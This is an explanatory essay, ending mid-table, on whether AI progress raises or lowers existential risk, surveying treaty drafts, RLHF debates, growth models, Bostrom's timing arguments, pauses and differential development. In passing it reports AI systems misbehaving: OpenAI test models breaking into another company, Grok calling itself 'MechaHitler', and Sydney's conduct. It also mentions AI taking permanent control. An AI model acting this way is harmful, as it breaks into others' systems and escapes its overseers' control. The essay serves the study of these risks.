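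To cause extinction directly, a pathogen would have to reach nearly every population, including remote islands and isolated communities, and kill almost everyone it reached. Quarantine, natural differences in immunity and emergency medicine would all have to fail. A smaller pandemic might still contribute to an existential catastrophe if it set off a nuclear war or gave a government a pretext for permanent emergency rule.

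Known pathogens are also unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, since humanity has survived the natural ones. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help to experts matters more for existential risk than help to novices, and that it comes sooner. On this view, the most relevant evidence is whether a model can substitute for the few people able to develop a new pathogen. Anthropic says its models have not crossed that threshold, but that this is much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

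## Is all AI progress bad for humanity's survival?

Many people who would restrict access to frontier AI are still happy for the models to improve. The uniformly negative view is broader: nearly every advance in AI raises existential risk, whoever ends up using it. The case for it has four premises:

1. Advances in AI are general and feed one another.
2. Each advance therefore brings superintelligence nearer, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.
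3. If superintelligence arrives sooner, people have less time to learn to control it.
4. The benefits of the advance for human survival are smaller than this loss.

An advance that meets all four premises makes an existential catastrophe more likely on balance. Because the view covers "nearly" all advances, one harmless model wouldn't refute it, but a large class of them would. Premise 4 counts only benefits for survival, so a model that taught millions of children to read could be well worth having and still be slightly harmful to humanity's chances of survival.

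### Strict and moderate opponents

The main campaigns against superintelligence do not claim that all AI progress is bad for humanity's survival. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence would kill everyone. On the book's website, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* calls for a worldwide halt to the race to build it, even if AI companies object. But *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same site, would let an international agency approve exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

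The campaign group ControlAI also focuses its opposition on superintelligence. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* (Leahy and Alfour) rejects a US ban on new data centers, partly because companies could build elsewhere or improve their algorithms. PauseAI's *FAQ* says most future AI would remain legal under its proposal, which covers only more powerful general systems. Keep The Future Human accepts even superhuman tools if they are narrow, and predicts that they will speed up medicine without general AI.

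These exceptions leave less room for general-purpose AI than they may appear to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published its own draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would preserve access to safe current AI applications. But according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft prohibits training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations unless it is specially authorized. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount. People could keep using such models, but developers would need that authorization to train new ones of that size.

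The draft on the book's website also restricts research into more efficient AI chips, better training methods, and kinds of AI other than machine learning. MIRI's draft also restricts research into more efficient chips, chip manufacturing and decentralized training, but it restricts other training methods only if they would significantly advance general-purpose AI toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing it needs. Both drafts therefore treat most progress at the frontier of general-purpose AI as dangerous. Within that field, this is close to the uniform view, but neither draft extends it to all AI.

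### A chip, a protein model and a school chatbot

A cheaper AI chip fits the four premises well. Suppose the computing used in the largest training runs normally grows fourfold a year, and a new chip halves the price of computing. A developer with the same budget can then buy twice as much, the equivalent of six months' growth. If computing is what limits progress, superintelligence arrives up to six months sooner. Safety researchers can use the chip too, but it doesn't replace the thinking time they lose.

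Premises 1 and 2 are much weaker for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. It can't write software or plan a project. Leahy and Alfour nevertheless mention it as an example of a "precursor" to superintelligence, without explaining how predicting protein shapes would help anyone build one. The most likely connection is that a famous success attracts money and talented people to AI.

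Even a weak connection to superintelligence could matter, because a protein model's benefit for survival may also be small. Suppose each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 percentage points to existential risk, and a protein model brings superintelligence forward by one day. That day would add about 0.003 points. If pandemics have a three-in-a-million chance of causing extinction each year, a protein model that removed this risk entirely for ten years would reduce existential risk by about the same amount. These numbers are all invented, and small changes to any of them would change which effect is larger. Premise 4 is therefore neither obviously true nor obviously false for a model like AlphaFold.

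A company might build a school chatbot just by writing instructions for an existing model. Under the book website's draft, this isn't a method for creating frontier models, and training runs below 10²² operations don't need approval. Nobody learns how to build a stronger system from the chatbot. It does bring in revenue for the developer of the underlying model, and how much that matters depends on how much extra investment speeds up AI.

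### When safety work speeds up progress

The best-known dispute over this question is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano helped develop it at OpenAI as a step toward controlling more powerful systems. Critics think it made chatbots so much more useful that it sped up the AI race more than it improved safety.

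In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) replied that RLHF had not been very important commercially. He thought ChatGPT would have been about as successful with ordinary training on examples of good conversations, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF anyway. In the comments on his post, a critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra AI investment, or 2–5% of all AI investment, broadly defined. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size could bring human-level general AI forward by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic thought each dollar of this extra money would speed up AI progress perhaps three to five times as much as a dollar of other AI investment, which would raise Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten.

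Two later developments favored the critic. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of launch. Microsoft then released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that the critic considered too badly behaved to sell. The critic took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable. However, the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was an outsider's guess.

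The critic also argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it had no safety benefit either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and in a different way matters. That is fair, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit.

At Christiano's rate, a school chatbot that raised AI investment by 0.01% would bring general AI forward by less than an hour. Thousands of such products could bring it forward by weeks. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes a similar point about larger risks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might avert other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because 35 releases that each carried a 2% risk would more likely than not cause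 extinction. The benefits of many small advances add up too, so accumulation alone doesn't establish premise 4.

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) extends the criticism of RLHF to other safety work. Company leaders may refuse to release a model while it has a problem they can see and understand. Fixing that problem lets them release the model sooner, which leaves less time for problems they haven't noticed. Dai therefore argues that it is better to make the hidden problems visible than to solve the obvious ones.

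A commenter objected that leaders don't reliably stop for visible problems. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders would release a flawed model anyway, fixing the flaw makes it safer without bringing its release forward. Dai's argument is therefore strongest for careful developers, who would have delayed the release. Another commenter thought that fear of advancing capabilities had discouraged researchers from trying useful safety ideas.

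### Do safety scores measure safety?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how far safety tests simply measure general ability. It combined 26 chat models' results on a dozen ability tests into one score per model, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on safety tests. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means more capable models tended to score as less safe.

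| Test | What it measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

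For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its ETHICS score rise, and advertise this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

The study shows that more capable models do better on some safety tests, whatever made them more capable. It doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable. The lower half of the table counts somewhat against the uniform view. More capable models were more sycophantic, so a method that reduced sycophancy would probably not be just another way of making models more capable. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and were far weaker than today's, so these correlations may have changed.

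### Learning from stronger models

Christiano also offers a reason to doubt premise 3. He expects most useful safety research to happen once AI systems are close to being dangerous, because researchers can then observe problems such as deception instead of guessing about them. A year of research at that stage is worth more than a year spent studying weak models.

Suppose superintelligence is ten years away, and each of the last two years is worth five times as much to safety researchers as each earlier one. The ten years are then worth 8 + (2 × 5) = 18 units. Losing an early year removes 1 unit, or about 6% of the total, while losing a late one removes 5 units, or 28%. If developers instead had the nearly dangerous models a year earlier, but superintelligence came no sooner, researchers would gain 4 units.

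Premise 3 is right that losing time is a loss, but it leaves out what researchers can do with that time. Christiano feared that holding AI back would make later progress faster and more abrupt, which would shorten the valuable final period. Another commenter replied that it would be better if everyone agreed not to rush at that point. Stronger models also help reckless developers as much as careful ones.

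Building stronger models in order to study them was easier to justify in 2023 than it is now. OpenAI's test models broke into another company in July 2026, so researchers already have serious failures to investigate. Restricting new models would not stop that work if researchers had access to the existing ones.

### "A climb to Armageddon"

In *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue that safety measures can increase the eventual harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so giving it to her makes the fall worse.

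The argument about AI has the same structure. A serious failure, which Cappelen and colleagues suggest defining as an event that kills at least 10,000 people, is certain. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse, so nobody should provide safety measures.

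The conclusion depends most on whether failure is certain. Suppose that without a safety measure, the first failure would kill 10,000 people, and that with the measure, it would come later and kill a million. If failure is certain either way, the measure leads to 990,000 more deaths. It saves lives on average only if it cuts the chance of failure to below one in 100, or below one in 800,000 if the later failure would kill all eight billion people.

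Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become that reliable, because fallible people have to design and operate the safeguards. Safeguards also get harder to improve as they near perfection, while causing damage takes no precision. AI could help with safety, but even if its help usually kept pace with the danger, it might briefly fall behind. In a separate exchange, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne challenge critics who think developers can give powerful AI human values. These are good reasons to doubt perfect safety, but they don't show that failure is certain.

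Focusing on the first failure also has a problem. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to bomb a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times deadlier, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. The paper accepts that you should save the village, but argues that AI is different because an early disaster might lead people to prevent a later one. On that argument, withholding safety measures would help only if the early disaster changed what developers did next. Otherwise, people would suffer both the small disaster and the large one.

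Other replies are to limit the damage when AI fails, or to accept the risk for the sake of AI's benefits. The authors think the same obstacles would defeat efforts to limit damage, but concede that some measures might both prevent failures and soften them. They consider betting on the benefits too speculative. In a forum discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that the main safety measure under debate is a pause, which is more like telling the climber to come down than giving her chalk. If anything, the paper's argument supports a pause, because a pause keeps AI less powerful.

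### The case for a simple rule

Someone could reject the view that all AI progress is bad for humanity's survival and still want a rule against all of it. A speed limit also forbids many drives that would have been safe. It works because police can measure speed more easily than they can judge each driver's skill.

A treaty against superintelligence faces a similar difficulty. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that inspectors would find it hard to tell benign AI from dangerous AI. Suppose they examine 1,000 projects, ten of which are dangerous, and have a 5% chance of approving each dangerous one. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A rule against all 1,000 avoids these mistakes but also stops 990 harmless projects, and developers could still work in secret.

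Those projects might include new medicines and ways to reduce other dangers, so delay has drawbacks too. A broad rule could be easier to enforce but harder to agree on, because it gives more countries and companies a reason to refuse to sign. Leahy and Alfour want international limits to take effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to accept them alone.

Enforcing a ban could add to other existential risks. The treaty on the book's website would let officials monitor the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research. Both draft treaties would allow military attacks on AI facilities as a last resort. These powers could provoke a war or help a government entrench itself, and a wider ban would give officials more people and projects to watch.

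The two draft treaties would limit computing power, to try to keep most of the simplicity of a broader ban with fewer drawbacks. A few companies control most of the supply of AI chips. MIRI would require monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could count chips and operations without judging what each project was for, and most small projects would fall outside the ban.

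But a computing limit gets weaker as training methods improve. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that training a model like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, once cost about $43,000 and now costs about $73. If better methods cut the computing needed to train a dangerous model 500-fold, a model that had needed 10²⁴ operations would need only 2 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which either draft requires a report. Governments would then have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods, and either would bring the rule closer to a ban on all progress.

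## Is all AI progress good for humanity's survival?

The opposite view is that nearly every advance in AI makes an existential catastrophe less likely. People often confuse this with the claim that faster AI progress makes people better off, but either can be true without the other. Suppose an advance saves ten million lives through better medicine but raises the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that added risk means eight million expected deaths. People alive today still gain on average, even though humanity is less likely to survive.

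### Who makes which claim

The investor Marc Andreessen makes this claim mostly about human welfare. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 argues that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and calls those deaths a form of murder. Andreessen doesn't weigh them against the chance of extinction because he thinks that chance is negligible. In an essay a few months earlier, he wrote that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

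Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Some supporters expect competition to keep AI safe. But one of the movement's founding texts says it has no particular loyalty to biological life, so the movement's goal may be the survival of intelligence in general, with or without humans.

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded a company that works on automating jobs, defends accelerating AI largely by its benefits to billions of people alive today, such as faster medical progress and greater prosperity (*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, 2026). Barnett admits that this case depends "in large part on the risk being low". Barnett also finds the very long-term arguments for delay weak and uncertain, but this is a much more modest position than claiming that acceleration prevents extinction.

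Several arguments support the claim that AI progress is good for humanity's survival. Advanced AI might end other dangers sooner, for instance by helping countries avoid war or detect new pathogens. It would also make societies richer, and richer societies may spend more on safety. Steady releases might give people time to adapt, whereas a long halt could end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities. And a pause might stop only the careful developers. The first two arguments apply to technology in general, and economists have developed them in some detail.

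### "Existential Risk and Growth"

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that human activity causes an existential catastrophe. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk, X, and the chance of long-term survival is e⁻ˣ. Long-term survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls toward zero quickly enough for X to stay finite.

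Some risk comes from living at a certain level of technology, as the world does with nuclear weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk. Suppose humanity has to pass through three stages of 50 years each, with yearly risks of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.05%, before it becomes safe. The yearly risks then add up to X = 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.175, and the chance of survival is 84%. If progress is twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years, X halves, and the chance of survival rises to 92%. The dangerous second stage arrives sooner, so people would see the yearly risk rise earlier even though the total risk is lower.

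Stopping forever at the first stage would be worse than either. The yearly risk would stay at 0.1%, so humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years, and its chance of survival would keep falling toward zero after that.

The benefit of a modest acceleration is smaller. In one simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard rate at 0.1% a year and the chance of long-term survival at about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

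Advancing itself also creates risk, which the paper calls transition risk. If ten experiments each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 9.6% whether they take one year or ten, although stopping before the last experiment would avoid its risk. If haste doubles the danger of each experiment, the total rises to 18.3%. But if experiments are safer when they happen together, speed can reduce transition risk.

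In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite building an AI with unknown but immediate effects as an example of transition risk. If most of the danger from superintelligence comes when developers first switch it on, moving past today's level of technology faster doesn't reduce that danger and may leave less time to prepare.

The current version, from December 2025, combines both kinds of risk. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's abstract, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes a passage with a qualification. If faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, the safest growth rate can be finite, and growth either slower or faster than that rate adds risk. 2PM nevertheless tells executives that slowing technological progress usually makes the collapse of civilization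 more likely. Drawing that conclusion about AI requires knowing whether AI is advancing more slowly than the safest rate.

### Will richer societies buy enough safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the hazard rate might eventually fall. As people get richer, another unit of consumption matters less to them and the future they could lose becomes more valuable, so they give up more consumption for safety. Risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

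In their example, the hazard rate is proportional to A × x², where A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential consumption that people actually consume. If technology doubles and people consume all the gains, x stays the same and the hazard rate doubles. If they consume no more than before and spend the gains on safety, x halves and the hazard rate also halves, since 2 × (½)² = ½. Growth therefore lets people buy more safety, but they have to choose to do so.

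The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number, γ. The higher γ is, the less another dollar matters to a rich person. In this model, long-term survival is possible only if γ is greater than 1 and safety spending can outpace the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 for γ, a common estimate. Aschenbrenner warned in the original 2020 paper that under less favorable assumptions, an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert.

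All of this assumes that a planner chooses the best policy. The slides include a case in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. Before those measures are taken into account, danger grows as a power of time. If the power is 0.5, humanity has about a 14% chance of long-term survival, and if it is 1.5, the chance is zero. Faster technological progress can therefore make catastrophe certain if safety policy doesn't keep up.

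AI policy may well fall short in this way. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that fear of rivals can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. Greater wealth might even pay for a faster race. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises a problem specific to AI. If developers lock in an AI system's values before people recognize the danger, society may never get the chance to spend its new wealth on safety.

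Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept much of this. They say their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main benefits that growth brings sooner. They suggest that Andreessen's manifesto might be read as opposing the sacrifices such regulation requires, and say their paper doesn't support that position. The argument about state risk also assumes that all technologies speed up together, so it doesn't cover a leap in AI without an equal leap in the means of controlling it.

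### What a ten-year delay costs

A simpler calculation shows what the disagreement about AI depends on. Suppose dangers other than AI have a 0.05% chance each year of causing an existential catastrophe, and safe superintelligence would remove them. A ten-year delay in building it then adds about 0.5 percentage points of risk. The delay helps humanity survive if it cuts the risk from AI by more than that, for instance from 10% to 9%. The table shows roughly how large the cut must be under other assumptions.

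| Yearly risk that AI would remove | 1-year delay | 10-year delay | 50-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 points | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.05% | 0.05 points | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 1.0 points | 4.9 points |
| 0.5% | 0.5 points | 4.9 points | 22 points |

The exact threshold is a little lower when AI is very dangerous, because a catastrophe during the delay may destroy a world that AI would have destroyed anyway. If superintelligence built today has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, a ten-year delay with a 0.05% yearly risk of other catastrophes has to reduce that chance by only 0.4 percentage points.

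Natural dangers such as asteroids hardly affect the calculation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the chance of extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.001% over a decade. A figure as high as 0.05% must come mostly from human-made dangers such as war and engineered pandemics. Superintelligence might remove only some of these dangers, and if it removed half, every threshold in the table would also halve.

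The other unknown is how quickly the risk from AI falls while people wait. If it starts at 10% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the first year of delay cuts it by 0.5 percentage points, ten times the 0.05 points that waiting adds. If safety work removes only 0.2% each year, the first year of delay cuts the risk by 0.02 points, so waiting does more harm than good. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses this kind of trade-off to estimate when to stop waiting, and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational. It also warns that selfish people who want to live longer would have reason to accept even more.

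### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom has argued for both safety and speed, depending on whose lives he counts. His 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" counted everyone who might ever live. A civilization that spread through space could last for billions of years, so delaying that spread by a few decades would lose a tiny fraction of its value, while extinction would lose nearly all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

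In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only how superintelligence would affect people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and superintelligence might cure aging. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if they survive its launch. If the launch has probability x of killing everyone, it still increases expected years of life when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means any x below about 97%.

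That model compares launching now with never launching. When waiting makes AI safer, the best time to launch depends on what people lose with each year of delay. With an average of 40 years left, an individual has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any year, which is 50 times the 0.05% chance of an existential catastrophe in the delay calculation. Ordinary deaths are a terrible loss to the people who die, but they don't threaten humanity's survival because others are born. The next table applies Bostrom's formula to a case where safety work removes 5% of the remaining AI risk each year, and compares the result with the wait that gives humanity the best chance of survival.

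| Risk from launching AI today | Best wait for the life expectancy of people now alive | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 46 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 77 years |

The two columns use the same assumptions about AI, so the difference comes entirely from what is being maximized. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance. He left the analysis of humanity's long-term survival for later work. The 2026 paper therefore neither withdraws the 2003 argument nor shows that speed makes extinction less likely.

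Life expectancy is a poor measure of existential risk for another reason. If an AI took permanent control but kept everybody healthy for centuries, this would be a success for people now alive in Bostrom's model, even though it could still be an existential catastrophe.

Even for people alive today, the best course in Bostrom's more detailed models is often to develop a system capable of superintelligence quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Like Christiano, he expects safety research to progress fastest at about that stage. A longer wait makes sense if treatments for aging arrive without superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that waiting 50 years to launch might be worthwhile if people were confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. He doesn't estimate how likely that is, although it could change the answer considerably.

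Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* objects that many people care about future generations, so a model that leaves those generations out misrepresents the interests even of people alive today. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept a 20% or even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. Bostrom can answer that his own paper makes no policy recommendation, and that refusing superintelligence also imposes a risk of death on people who didn't agree to it. But neither reply addresses Häggström's point about preferences. If most people would turn down the gamble, a longer life expectancy is not enough to show that the gamble is good for them.

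### How a pause can backfire

A delay that would lower risk in theory may raise it when companies and governments try to carry it out. Suppose a careful developer would be the first to build superintelligence, with a 5% chance of catastrophe. Pausing could cut this to 3%, but a careless rival, whose system has a 15% chance of catastrophe, might then finish first. If the rival has a 30% chance of overtaking, the total risk with a pause is 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 15% = 6.6%, which is higher than the 5% without one. The pause reduces the risk only if the rival's chance of overtaking is below one in six.

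Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could fail. If it comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programs with less public oversight. If chips and training methods keep improving during a pause, AI may advance suddenly when it ends. A short pause could also turn into a permanent ban, leaving humanity exposed to the dangers AI might have removed.

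These problems depend heavily on who pauses. Bostrom prefers that a leading developer use up its own lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new enforcement powers and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so such a pause would have to be short. A binding agreement among all the main countries could allow a longer pause and keep rivals from overtaking. Limits on chip and training research, like those in MIRI's draft treaty, could also make a sudden leap after the pause less likely. But Bostrom worries that enforcing a tight global agreement could eventually lead to a totalitarian system.

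Some people want to slow AI progress without halting it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes Ball, who signed the July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter, as saying that most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. The danger of a permanent ban applies much less to this proposal, but a careless rival could still overtake anyone who slowed down alone.

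### Which effect is larger?

An AI advance can reduce other existential risks but increase the risk from AI by more. For example, a model might speed up both vaccine design and AI research. Better vaccines might cut existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, but superintelligence might arrive two years sooner, losing safety work that would have cut its risk by one point. The model would then add 0.9 points of risk on balance, even if the vaccines saved millions of lives. To defend the claim that all AI progress is good for humanity's survival, one would have to show that such cases almost never happen, which no number of examples of useful AI can do.

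*Safe Stasis Fallacy* accepts that standing still is dangerous but points out that moving ahead is also dangerous, and that either risk could be larger. Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by giving safety teams an extra six months with an existing model and measuring how much its dangerous behavior declined. A large improvement would favor delay. If nearly all the improvement came from studying newer models, holding those models back would help much less.

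It would also help to know whether AI lowers other dangers in practice. The backlog of unrepaired software flaws in 2026 shows that a tool for defenders doesn't automatically make everyone safer. For pandemics, the question is how much sooner AI would get a vaccine to most of the world, since designing one is only the first step.

If the argument from wealth is right, AI companies and governments will spend a growing share of their resources on safety as they get richer. If that share stays flat or falls while AI revenue multiplies, the Kuznets curve does not describe AI well, at least until competition eases.

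## Can safer uses of AI be advanced without the dangerous ones?

Someone who rejects both uniform views can think that some advances in AI lower existential risk while others raise it, and that people should speed up the helpful advances relative to the harmful ones. This policy, called differential development, is meant to change the order in which technologies arrive.

Suppose that in 24 months AI will let small groups make a new weapon, and that a defense will be ready in 30 months, leaving a gap of six months. Getting the defense four months sooner would cut the gap to two months, but only if the weapon didn't also arrive sooner. Some of the work on the defense will probably help the weapon's makers too. If the defense arrives s months sooner and a fraction f of that speed-up carries over to the weapon, a gap of g months becomes g − s(1 − f). In this example, if half of the four months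 carries over, the gap is four months instead of two. If f is greater than 1, the work speeds up the weapon more than the defense, and the gap grows.

### From vaccines to AI tools

Bostrom proposed the idea in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought that nobody could perfectly enforce a ban on a technology with large commercial value, and that for some technologies, such as self-replicating machines, a single breach could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast each technology developed, and perhaps which came first. He wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come before new biological weapons.

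Bostrom also put superintelligence on the list of technologies to promote. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help with other dangers. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, applies the same principle to AI and concludes that methods of making AI safe should come before powerful AI. A person could accept both conclusions, but they would lead to different spending. To apply the principle, someone must first judge what each technology will do.

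Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a general approach to innovation policy. They recommend favoring three kinds of technology, which Sandberg illustrates:

- Safety technologies change the risky technology itself. Coded locks on nuclear weapons are an example, although the US military resisted them for years and may have set the codes to all zeros.
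- Defensive technologies leave the risky technology alone but reduce the harm it does, as seat belts do.
- Substitutes do the same job with less danger, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, added a political argument in November 2023. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes his fear that AI and surveillance could let a 500-person elite, or even a five-person board, control a whole country. Buterin therefore wanted defenses that don't depend on a central authority, an approach he called "d/acc", for defensive (or decentralized, or differential) acceleration. His favorite example is Switzerland, which is hard to invade and has long governed itself freely. Where defense is difficult, he expects people to end up ruled by whoever is strong enough to protect them. Nielsen is sympathetic but notes that Buterin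 doesn't explain what would make markets pay for defense, which they tend to undersupply.

In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin addressed the objection he found most compelling, that speeding up good technologies wouldn't be enough because building all these defenses might take decades, while superintelligence might be six years away. He would start with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to do catastrophic harm, since this would give them a reason to secure it.

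If that proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. One set of signatures would cover every chip, so the bodies couldn't switch off only one country's chips. The three bodies would still hold a great deal of central power, which d/acc was supposed to avoid.

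In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the research organization Forethought applies differential development to uses of AI. It recommends speeding up work on tools for forecasting, fact-checking, and negotiating and verifying agreements, along with automated safety research, systems that detect new pathogens, and other tools that address particular dangers. People could do this by collecting training data, writing tests for developers to aim at, building better interfaces, or persuading companies to set aside computing power for these uses.

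Forethought doesn't expect to bring any tool forward by decades, and commercially attractive ones might arrive only weeks or months sooner. But AI is changing so fast that a few months could determine whether a defense arrives before the danger. Forethought also notes that anyone can speed up a useful tool alone, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require many parties to agree. Sandberg calls this the benign side of the unilateralist's curse, because a good project needs only one funder to see its value.

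### Can anyone predict, separate and steer?

Differential development works only if people can predict what an advance will do, separate its useful part from its dangerous part, and direct money or access accordingly.

Predictions about how a technology will be used have a poor record. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar and let him publish it, and American engineers then used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, as with the energy of a nuclear bomb, or when the technology improves in small steps. He considers general-purpose technologies among the hardest to judge, and frontier AI is one of them. The effects of a narrow tool, such as one that screens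 DNA orders, are much easier to predict.

Safer uses are harder still to separate from dangerous ones when both depend on general skills. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it hadn't trained Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. This makes sense, because working out why a program fails on some unexpected input is also a large part of working out how to attack it. A funder who wanted only better programming would therefore have got better hacking too.

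A developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training, but Tse and colleagues report that "unlearning" methods have tended to hide it instead of erasing it. They also report that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best of these methods. Even if the knowledge is erased, a user may be able to supply it again in a prompt. A developer can also train dangerous knowledge into separate modules and withhold them, but this has worked only at small scale. These methods also suit facts better than skills. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data, but a model that couldn't reason would be of little use.

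Safer applications are easier to separate from dangerous ones than safer abilities are. A charity could build a treaty-checking tool on an existing model without making the model more capable, although its payments to the developer would help fund the next model.

Solar power is the best evidence that people can steer technology. Public concern about fossil fuels supported research long before solar panels could compete, and the price per panel then fell by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the price to about 11% of the original (0.8¹⁰). Funders have begun to support defensive technology. According to 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a program inspired by Buterin's essay. Such programs receive a tiny fraction of what the largest companies spend on general-purpose AI.

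The policy also involves slowing the dangerous technologies. Sandberg concludes from the history of bans that they tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority decides. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap, portable and popular, which describes a downloaded model almost perfectly. Training a frontier model does need large and visible facilities, but many people want the result and no single authority is in charge. On this evidence, limiting who builds frontier AI would be difficult, but still easier than controlling who uses weights that are already public.

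### Five advances

The table gives tentative judgments of how five advances would change each route to catastrophe. Interpretability means working out what is happening inside a model.

| Advance | Deliberate misuse | Loss of control | War or racing | Power concentration |
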